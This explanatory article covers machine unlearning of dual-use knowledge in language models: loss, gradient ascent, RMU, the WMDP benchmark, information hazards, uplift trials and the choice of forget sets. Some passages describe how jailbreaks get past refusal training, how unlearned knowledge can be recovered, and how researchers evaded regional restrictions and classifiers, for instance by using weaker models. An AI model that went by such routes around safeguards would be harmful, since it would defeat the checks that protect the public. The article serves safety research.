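# Deciding which knowledge AI systems should be made to forget

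## How AI systems are made to forget

Selective forgetting refers to methods for keeping chosen knowledge out of an AI model or removing it after training. Researchers first worked on it for privacy, so that a company could honour a person's request to delete their data. A newer and harder use concerns dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or a malicious actor design a deadly pathogen. Almost everyone would agree that a model should keep the fact that viruses need a host cell and lose step-by-step instructions for producing smallpox, but much of virology falls between these extremes. Gene therapy, for instance, uses viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells.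 *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that benefit but still judged that wide public access to information about viral vectors could do active harm.

### How a model acquires knowledge

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these in a very long series of small corrections. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. The first and longest round of training, called pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text, and is followed by shorter rounds on narrower material, called fine-tuning.

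Loss measures a model's prediction error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The loss for a passage is the sum or average of its tokens' losses. Perplexity, which is easier to interpret, is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were picking each token from four equally likely candidates.

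Low loss and low perplexity on a virology paper mean that the model predicts the paper's text well. They don't measure whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. Anthropic lists a similar limitation of its own experiments, which measured next-token prediction and not performance on real tasks.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns individual facts. They took partly trained copies of OLMo, a model whose makers publish its training data, and resumed pretraining. They added to the ordinary text short passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, which could not have been in the earlier training data. After each training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the missing words in a set of test sentences. Some of these repeated a passage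 word for word, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several statements from it.

Each time a passage came up, the probability of the right answer rose immediately, most for the verbatim sentences and least for the combined ones. It then fell as training moved on to other text. Ten identical copies of a passage, shown a hundred steps apart, produced larger gains than ten paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and the two probabilities were about the same by the end of the run. On this account, a model knows a fact when many small gains add up to more than many small losses. This is consistent with *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), which reports that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it.

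A language model has no equivalent of a database row that an administrator can delete to remove a fact. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that training spreads what a model learns over millions or billions of parameters, and that the same parameters serve many facts and contexts, so a change aimed at one piece of knowledge can damage unrelated knowledge. For example, a model probably uses largely the same parameters to complete a sentence from an immunology textbook as to complete one about making a virus more transmissible.

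### The forget set and the retain set

Because nobody can point to the knowledge inside the model, developers use examples to specify what it should forget. They assemble a forget set of texts, questions or topics that represent what the model should not know, and a retain set that represents what it should still know. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a retain set as typically having two parts, general knowledge and neighbours of the target. Neighbours are material that resembles the forget set but that the developer wants to keep. If the target is dangerous virology, the neighbours are the rest of virology, which vaccine researchers need.

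The ideal result is easy to state. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 180 papers, describe it as the model that one would get by training again from the start on everything except the forget set. For large models that is generally infeasible. Training is too expensive to repeat, and outside auditors have no access to the proprietary data they would need to check the result. Researchers therefore settle for an approximation, and most of them approach it through some version of one formula. In the form that Shankar and colleagues give, further training looks for the parameters θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

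L_retain(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

Training minimizes L_retain − λL_forget, where L_retain is the model's loss on the retain set, L_forget is its loss on the forget set, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. This teaches the model to predict the forget set badly while still predicting the retain set well. A larger λ makes the model lose more of the target knowledge, but also more of everything else. Some papers put the weight on the retain term instead, which makes no substantive difference. *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, from September 2026, still describes the field's usual objective as this balance of a forget term and a retain term.

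The formula assumes that the forget set and the retain set have already been chosen. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the forget set as examples inside an "unlearning scope" and the retain set as examples outside it, so somebody must fix the scope before the optimisation begins. If an introductory virology textbook were put in the forget set, the same formula would be used to remove it. A better algorithm can follow the chosen scope more closely, but this is not evidence that the scope is right.

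Choosing the weight λ is also a judgement, since it sets how much legitimate knowledge a developer will give up for a given reduction in hazardous knowledge. Researchers even disagree about which term should have priority. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) treat retention as the main task and allow forgetting only under a do-no-harm constraint. They contrast this with earlier work by Reisizadeh and colleagues, who put forgetting first.

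### Filtering, confining and unlearning

Pretraining data filtering removes text containing the unwanted knowledge before the model is trained. The developer first describes the kind of text to exclude. A classifier, a smaller program, then scores each document in the training collection, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. The developer then pretrains the model on the rest. If the classifier catches everything in the forget set, none of that set enters training, so filtering produces the ideal model directly.

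Filtering pretraining data is inflexible. Anthropic, which has filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in earlier work, calls filtering a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer who wants a second version, say for a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology, has to pay for a second pretraining run. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

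A second approach lets the model learn the knowledge but confines it to a part that the developer can later delete or keep. In GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), a method that AE Studio developed with Anthropic, each category of dual-use knowledge has its own group of extra neurons, and only that group learns from text in the category.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines its goal for safety purposes as a system that neither shows nor retains the knowledge in the forget set and performs as before on unrelated tasks. The developer runs a short round of further training with the forget-and-retain objective in place of the ordinary one, then tests the result twice. To estimate how much hazardous knowledge remains, researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public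 multiple-choice test by Li and colleagues. To check performance on other tasks, they often use MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Both tests give four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest way to unlearn is to run training backwards. In ordinary training, the program computes the gradient of the loss, written ∇L, which records for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter increased a little. It then takes a small step of size η downhill:

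θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Gradient ascent flips the sign and uses the forget set:

θ_new = θ + η · ∇L_forget(θ)

Each step lowers the probability the model assigns to the texts in the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) counts this method among the most widely adopted for unlearning. It is a good starting point because it takes one line of code to implement.

Gradient ascent also has an obvious defect. The loss cannot fall below zero, but it has no upper limit, because minus the logarithm of a probability keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. Gradient ascent can therefore always raise the loss further by damaging the model more. The model tested by Xiao and colleagues began with 64.4 percent on the biology questions of WMDP and 59.8 percent on MMLU, and after gradient ascent alone it scored 24.7 percent on both. It had forgotten the dangerous biology and apparently everything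 else MMLU tests.

Adding a retain term should prevent this, but in Xiao and colleagues' biology experiment a simple weighted sum did almost nothing, leaving MMLU at 25.1 percent. The same sum worked much better on the cybersecurity questions, where MMLU was 55.6 percent. The problem is that the two halves of the objective often pull the same parameter in opposite directions. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare the two pulls for each parameter and discard the forgetting pull wherever it conflicts with the retaining one. The biology score then stayed near chance, at 26.0 percent, and MMLU recovered to 54.1 percent, still almost six points below where it started.

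### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Li and colleagues' method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), targets the model's activations rather than its output probabilities. Activations are the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next while it processes a token. RMU is designed to scramble these numbers early on whenever the text is hazardous, so that the later layers can't use them.

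The procedure begins with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other receives the updates. The researchers choose a layer and draw a random direction u, a list of random numbers scaled to length one, which they keep fixed throughout. They multiply it by a constant c, which makes the target large. The forget loss is then

L_forget = average over tokens t in the forget set of ‖M_updated(t) − c · u‖²

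where M_updated(t) stands for the activations of the updated copy at the chosen layer, and the double bars with the square denote squared distance. Training that shrinks this loss drags the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point. The retain loss does the opposite job for harmless text:

L_retain = average over tokens t in the retain set of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

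The retain loss grows when the updated copy processes ordinary text differently from the original. Training minimizes L_forget + α · L_retain, where α weights the retain loss against the forget loss, and adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it. Both terms are added because the forget loss measures the activations' distance from a noise target, not prediction error. That distance reaches zero once the activations match the target, so minimizing it cannot continue without limit, as gradient ascent can.

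For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues collected papers on WMDP's topics from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. They left out the test questions themselves because they wanted a method that removes a whole area of knowledge from limited samples. They had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computer science, but RMU worked better when the retain set looked nothing like the forget set, since otherwise the model relearned what it was losing. So they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The algorithm therefore had examples of hazardous biology to remove and general prose to keep, but nothing that marked harmless virology as knowledge to keep, and the model got worse at harmless virology as a result.

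RMU cut the WMDP biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify), from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and its cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 percent. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. Results were similar on two larger models. The small drop in MMLU may be partly due to the settings used. When Xiao and colleagues ran RMU for comparison, the biology score fell to 28.0 percent, but MMLU fell from 59.8 to 50.1 percent. Li and colleagues also chose not to remove chemistry knowledge. They had written the chemistry questions and considered them useful for measuring hazard, but were unsure that the benefit of removal outweighed the harm to the model's general abilities.

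### Forgetting compared with refusing

Most safeguards on deployed models try to block harmful output instead of removing knowledge. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. Output classifiers are separate programs that check what the model produces and block dangerous content, often alongside other classifiers that check what the user types. Anthropic uses both refusal training and classifiers, and states that neither changes the knowledge in the underlying model. A determined attacker may therefore reach that knowledge with a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the defences. Li and colleagues argue for unlearning on the grounds that a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it, even after a successful jailbreak.

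The same property makes forgetting more drastic than refusal. A model refuses one request at a time, so a developer can in principle tune it to answer the vaccine researcher's question, but removal applies to every user of that model, whatever their reason for asking.

In practice the two are less distinct than the words suggest. Shankar and colleagues sort unlearning results into three levels. At the lowest, behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the knowledge under ordinary prompting. At the middle level, the internal traces are weaker but still present. At the highest, which they call true forgetting, the model behaves like one that never trained on the forget set. They place most gradient-based methods at the lowest level and find that none of the methods they reviewed reaches the highest. Li and colleagues checked for hidden knowledge after RMU by training a linear probe,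 a very simple classifier, to read the answers to WMDP questions from the model's activations. The probe did only slightly better than chance, which rules out the crudest kind of concealment but little else. Barez and colleagues point out that further training can often restore knowledge that unlearning has removed.

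## What makes a piece of knowledge harmful

Removing knowledge from an AI system affects harmless users too, so a developer needs a strong reason to do it. The usual reason is that the knowledge poses an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The size of the risk therefore depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

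Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out alone. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options, and learning which ones experts fear helps them. Concealment can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. A developer who published a detailed forget set would risk drawing attention to the knowledge it covers.

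Dual use describes what knowledge can be used for, which is separate from how much risk comes from spreading it. Metallurgy is used to build both bridges and tanks, yet nobody proposes removing it from language models. A tested recipe for a nerve agent is an information hazard even though it has almost no peaceful use.

The definition excludes false content and offensive content. False medical advice can kill, but the remedy is to correct it, and a wrong recipe for a pathogen makes its reader less dangerous. Offensive content can distress people without enabling anyone to do anything. Private information comes closer to meeting the definition, since a home address is true and can help a stalker. But the harm falls on an identifiable person who can agree to disclosure or ask for deletion, and nobody has the authority to make those decisions for virology.

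### The same knowledge in different hands

In Bostrom's example, the bare idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. A schoolchild couldn't act on the same idea without the developer's training and resources.

How dangerous a piece of knowledge is depends on circumstances as much as on the reader. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, describes getting information out of a model as one small step in a long process. An attacker must still obtain materials, build and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The same text is less dangerous if DNA suppliers screen their orders, and more dangerous if the disease has no treatment.

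For practical purposes, it is fair to treat some texts, such as complete instructions for producing smallpox, as harmful whoever reads them. But they are harmful because of facts about the world outside the text, namely that smallpox is deadly and contagious and that almost no user of a public chatbot has a legitimate need to produce it.

Commonly available facts are at the other extreme. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, it said that these targeted help with extended, end-to-end work on a weapon, and only help that added to what people could already do without language models. They were not meant to block single pieces of common information, such as sarin's chemical formula. Any full procedure for making sarin includes the formula, but someone who has only the formula is scarcely closer to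 having sarin.

### An expected-value test

To decide whether to remove something, a developer has to add up the effects on everyone who might use the model. A simple rule is to remove an item if

N × u × H > B

where N is the number of people likely to attempt misuse, u is the uplift, H is the harm if one of them succeeds, and B is the benefit that everyone else loses. Uplift here means the misuser's chance of success with the knowledge in the model minus their chance using the other means available to them.

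Suppose that ten people a year would try to misuse a laboratory procedure, that the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and that one success would kill 100,000 people. Keeping the procedure in the model would then cause an expected 10 × 0.001 × 100,000, or 1,000, deaths a year. If removing it would slow medical research enough to cause 200 deaths a year, removal is the better choice under the rule. These numbers and all those in the table are invented.

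| Invented case | N | u | H (deaths) | N × u × H | B (lives) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 10 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 200 | Remove |
| Same procedure, mostly available elsewhere | 10 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 100 | 200 | Keep |
| Same availability, far deadlier pathogen | 10 | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 200 | Remove |
| Single textbook fact | 10 | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 1 | 20 | Keep |

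The first conclusion reverses if the uplift is ten times smaller, and reverses again if the severity is then a hundred times greater. The break-even uplift is B / (N × H), which is one extra success in 5,000 attempts for the full procedure and one in 500,000 for the deadlier pathogen. No study with human participants could detect differences that small, so a developer has to infer them from cruder evidence.

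The rule also overstates the benefit of removal, because it assumes that removal eliminates the whole uplift. If a method leaves half of the uplift, the left side should be halved, but legitimate users may lose just as much.

### Information available elsewhere

If a misuser could find the same material in a library, u is close to zero, even if the text looks frightening. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that early controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models substantially increased threat-related capability beyond what people could do with the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several trials, including a 2024 exercise with 15 teams in which adding a language model to web access made no significant difference.

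Later results are less reassuring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked at a computer on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). What novices could find online is therefore a poor guide to what they will find and understand. A model can select the relevant material, explain it and answer follow-up questions.

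Availability lowers B as well as u, because an honest student can also look up a fact that is in a textbook. The two may fall by different amounts. A trained virologist may lose only a few minutes without the model's help, whereas a novice may not know which textbook to open.

The result also depends on what the developer counts as already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, describes a small trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing model, rather than with the internet. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using only their assigned model. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with a rival model is a reasonable way to estimate what one more release adds. But if every developer does this, each release can look harmless while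 the total help available to people who misuse models keeps growing.

### Hands-on skill

Written knowledge may also matter less than skill. Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for what people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A model that has learned the relevant text may still be unable to supply the skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest test of this so far. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together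 model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. The models seemed most useful for cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about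 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and substantial help.

People with models also got further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Even so, they grew less confident over the study that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Models may still give novices some uplift despite this result. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, and its models date from mid-2025. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that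 evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors adds that it addressed a single threat, the untrained novice. It would be much harder to study whether models help teams of experts design something new.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of transcripts and notebooks from the DNA assembly task, also weakens the conclusion that missing skill explains the failures. The original analysis credited 56 participants in the model group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. By the paper's count, only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given wrong advice,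 and the 2026 models tested for the paper no longer made several of the same mistakes.

If lack of skill were the only barrier to causing harm, removing knowledge from a model would achieve little, because the barrier would remain either way. But to the extent that wrong advice from models was the barrier, better models will lower it, and removing the relevant knowledge could restore it.

### Rare catastrophes and unknown probabilities

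When H is very large, it can dominate the sum even if success is unlikely. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely success is. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. They asked for the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2 percent.

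Parry and colleagues also asked what would follow if a repeat of the trial found that models raised success from 5 to 25 percent. The median risk rose by 0.4 percentage points, to 0.7 percent. Taken literally, that increase means 400 extra expected deaths for an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, and 40,000 for one that kills ten million. Such figures can show which assumption matters most, but they are too uncertain to decide a close case. They also describe the risk from models in general, so a developer deciding about one topic in one model would have to guess how much of the increase comes from that topic in that model.

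*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70 percent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. But agreement that the risk is rising doesn't give us a value for u. Guerra points out that researchers can't test the whole pathway, because that would mean letting someone build a weapon.

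### Precaution and open inquiry

Supporters of precaution argue that a developer should not wait for better numbers, because proof might come only after a disaster. Removing too much knowledge inconveniences researchers, but the developer can restore it in a later version. Removing too little could lead to a pandemic, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to safeguards when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections before determining that the model needed them, and said it might relax them later. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, acknowledges in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists have no consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, but he argues for prudence because a single failure could destroy public trust in science and medicine for years.

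This argument is persuasive for detailed help with pathogens that could start a pandemic, where the harm is extreme and few people have a legitimate need for the help. It weakens as the topic broadens, because even a tiny probability of a large enough catastrophe can justify removing almost anything. Removing too much can also be catastrophic, for instance if it delays a vaccine during a natural pandemic, and a developer who sets a filter's threshold very cautiously accepts that risk.

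Defenders of open inquiry start from what Bostrom calls a commonly held presumption in favour of knowledge. The benefits of knowledge are spread over many people who can't say in advance which fact they will need, so any estimate of them will probably leave some out. A catastrophe is easier to imagine and therefore to count. On this view, anyone who wants to remove knowledge should have to show a specific and substantial risk. Scientists raised similar concerns in the dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu papers. Removal also concentrates knowledge among those with other sources, such as states and well-funded laboratories, and leaves students in poor countries and independent researchers with less.

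Bostrom himself lists accepted exceptions to the presumption, including national security and patients' anonymity. Removing a passage from one model also restricts inquiry less than banning the book it came from, though the difference shrinks as more people rely on models to find and understand the literature.

Some people would refuse to weigh the benefits of knowledge against its harms at all. The EA Forum's entry *Information hazard* says that whether to suppress information depends partly on moral views, such as that knowledge is good in itself or that it is wrong to restrict personal liberty. Someone who holds these views may deny that lost understanding can be weighed against lost lives. Others may hold that nobody should knowingly supply the means of mass murder, whatever the benefits. Weighing benefits against harms also raises a problem of fairness, because the people who would die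 in an outbreak may not be those who gained from the research.

These objections show that the test can't be the only consideration. But a developer still has to decide, and if they don't compare the two sides, the knowledge stays in the model by default. The test is most useful for identifying lopsided cases, where every plausible set of numbers leads to the same decision. When different plausible numbers lead to different decisions, the developer is making a value judgement and should say so.

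### When the users are scientists

The hardest cases involve experts doing work that could be legitimate. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which working scientists, or services reselling Claude access to them, used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions or otherwise hidden who they were or what they were doing. Anthropic withheld their names and does not claim that they intended harm.

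In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The proposal involved civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. Similar research could support vaccines. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help identify a natural pandemic strain early or help someone create one. The researcher used two of the weakest models because the classifiers covered the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

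The remaining cases look more innocent. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a full grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by deleting a gene. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would equally help someone who wanted to preserve or enhance that gene's function. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with therapeutic goals, and one of them told Claude to be vague in progress reports about the identity of certain agents.

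The expected-value test is inconclusive here. The users already had skills and laboratories, so even modest help might matter more to them than to a novice, but they could also have done much of the work without a model. N is unknown because nobody can tell how many of them, if any, were misusers. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling" in The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

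Even scientists may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. It concludes that a classifier can't allow the benefits of highly technical dual-use knowledge while preventing the harms, because the classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent. Anthropic favours giving access to vetted users instead. Developers who use selective forgetting have even less evidence of a user's intent, because they choose the forget set before any user makes a request.

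## What is to be forgotten: a text, a fact, a skill or a use

Before developers can assemble a forget set, they have to decide whether they want the model to forget a particular text, a fact, a general skill, or a harmful use of an otherwise useful concept. Researchers use the word "unlearning" for all four, but a method can succeed at one and fail at the others.

SQL injection is an attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website and the site mistakenly runs them. Suppose version 4 of a program for running online shops has a flaw that allows this attack. A hacker has posted a tutorial on exploiting the flaw, and the program's maker has published a warning that shop owners should upgrade. A model's training data includes both.

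Removing the influence of the text means the model behaves as if it had never trained on the tutorial. Removing the fact means the model retains no information about the flaw in version 4, whether from the tutorial, the warning or anywhere else. Removing the skill means the model can't find or exploit injection flaws in any software, including software that nobody has written about. Removing the use means the model won't help anyone attack a shop but still helps owners protect theirs. The table shows which requests the model could still meet if each kind of removal worked perfectly.

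| Request | Text | Fact | Skill | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does version 4 have an injection flaw? | Yes, from the maker's warning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Find the injection flaws in my new code | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Write an attack on a shop that runs version 4 | Yes | Only if the model finds the flaw itself | No | No |

Researchers don't agree on what to call these targets. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), "untraining" means removing the influence of specific examples, and "unlearning" means removing the whole kind of material that the examples represent. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose almost the reverse, reserving "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data and using words such as suppression, editing or alignment for everything else. By their definition, most work on dangerous knowledge isn't unlearning.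 Li and colleagues, for example, put biology papers in their forget set only as samples of the field they wanted the model to lose.

### Removing a text

For texts, the ideal of a model retrained without the forget set has an exact definition. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the data that remains when F is taken away. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares the range of models that each procedure could produce, and how likely each one is. Unlearning is exact if

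Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(R).

The approximate version requires only that the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ. Researchers can measure the distance in the models' parameters or in their behaviour. One common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires that for every set S of possible models,

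Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are close to zero, no test can reliably tell the unlearned model from one that never trained on F.

A model that refuses every question about the forget set usually fails this standard, because a model retrained without the forget set would try to answer and would sometimes be right. Facts that also appear in the retain set must survive, since the retrained model would have learned them there. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a newspaper that has its article about an earthquake in Tokyo deleted. The model should still know about the earthquake from Wikipedia.

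Jeung and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether unlearning methods can make this distinction. They used GPT-4 to invent 120 professors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and turned these into profiles in five documents of different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 professors of its own. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, on all five documents and then tried to remove one document's influence. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on only the other four. Because the professors are fictitious, the researchers knew exactly which documents supported each fact, which is nearly impossible to establish for real web data.

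The table gives results for four of the nine variants of existing methods that were tested. Scores measure how closely the model's answers match the wording of the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect match. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) trains the model to treat forget-set texts as responses to avoid. Task Arithmetic for Unlearning runs gradient ascent on the passages the model has memorised best, then subtracts the parameter changes that further training on the forget set would cause.

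| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the retained documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Trained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task Arithmetic for Unlearning | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

The model trained without the document lacked the facts found only in that document and almost nothing else, but none of the nine unlearning variants came close to this result. Gradient ascent removed the most target knowledge, along with about half of the shared facts. RMU kept more of the shared facts but also most of the target knowledge. Most methods stopped the model from reproducing the document's wording, though it could still answer questions about the content.

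Most methods damaged facts that appear in both the forget set and the retained documents more than facts found only in the retained documents. This makes sense because the forget loss acts directly on the shared facts. Giving more weight to the retain loss helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off and the model kept more of what it was supposed to forget.

The researchers' stopping rule makes the damage look somewhat worse. They ran every method until the score for facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70, so some loss was inevitable. Stopping earlier would have preserved more knowledge but probably removed less of the target. Jeung and colleagues argue that methods that fail on such clean data are unlikely to succeed on real data. That's plausible, but these models learned the profiles in five passes of fine-tuning, and knowledge acquired over a whole pretraining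 run may respond differently to unlearning.

Developers also have to find the texts, which is difficult even for something as well defined as a song. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found passages matching "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training collection. The song's lyrics also turn up in a code file, a news report about a flash mob and a sandwich review. Text can also match a song without coming from it. About a fifth of a newer song, "Red Terror", matched text in a collection older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

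Jha and colleagues then tested what happens when a developer uses automatic search to find the texts to be forgotten. They built a forget set for 50 works with a standard keyword search, ran an unlearning method on six models, and counted how many passages each model could still recite. The count fell by an average of 21.4 percent for the requested works and 23.4 percent for works nobody had asked to remove. When they instead put the exact test passages in the forget set, the models almost completely stopped reciting the requested works, but also lost other works and, in some cases, general abilities.

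The researchers wanted to stop the models from reciting a work without making them forget what it is about. A model that can no longer recite *Harry Potter* should still know that Harry sleeps in the cupboard under the stairs. This aim makes sense for copyright, which protects wording and not facts. A developer who wants a model to forget dangerous knowledge needs nearly the opposite, because a paraphrased protocol for producing a pathogen is as dangerous as the original.

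### Removing a fact

The retraining standard can also be the wrong test for dangerous knowledge. If two papers describe how to produce smallpox and only one is in the forget set, a model that meets the standard perfectly can still describe how to do it. If the invented professors' profiles, which all five documents share, were dangerous facts, the retrained model's score of 98.3 would be a failure, and Task Arithmetic for Unlearning, which did the most damage to the shared facts, would look like the best of the nine variants.

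To remove a fact completely, a developer would need to find every text that states it in any wording. Even that might not be enough, because a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from others it retains. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with images. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the training images included people's own photographs of the character.

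It is also unclear what forgetting a fact includes. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of their film adaptations. The training data can't settle these questions, so a developer has to decide what the model may say, and another developer could reasonably decide differently.

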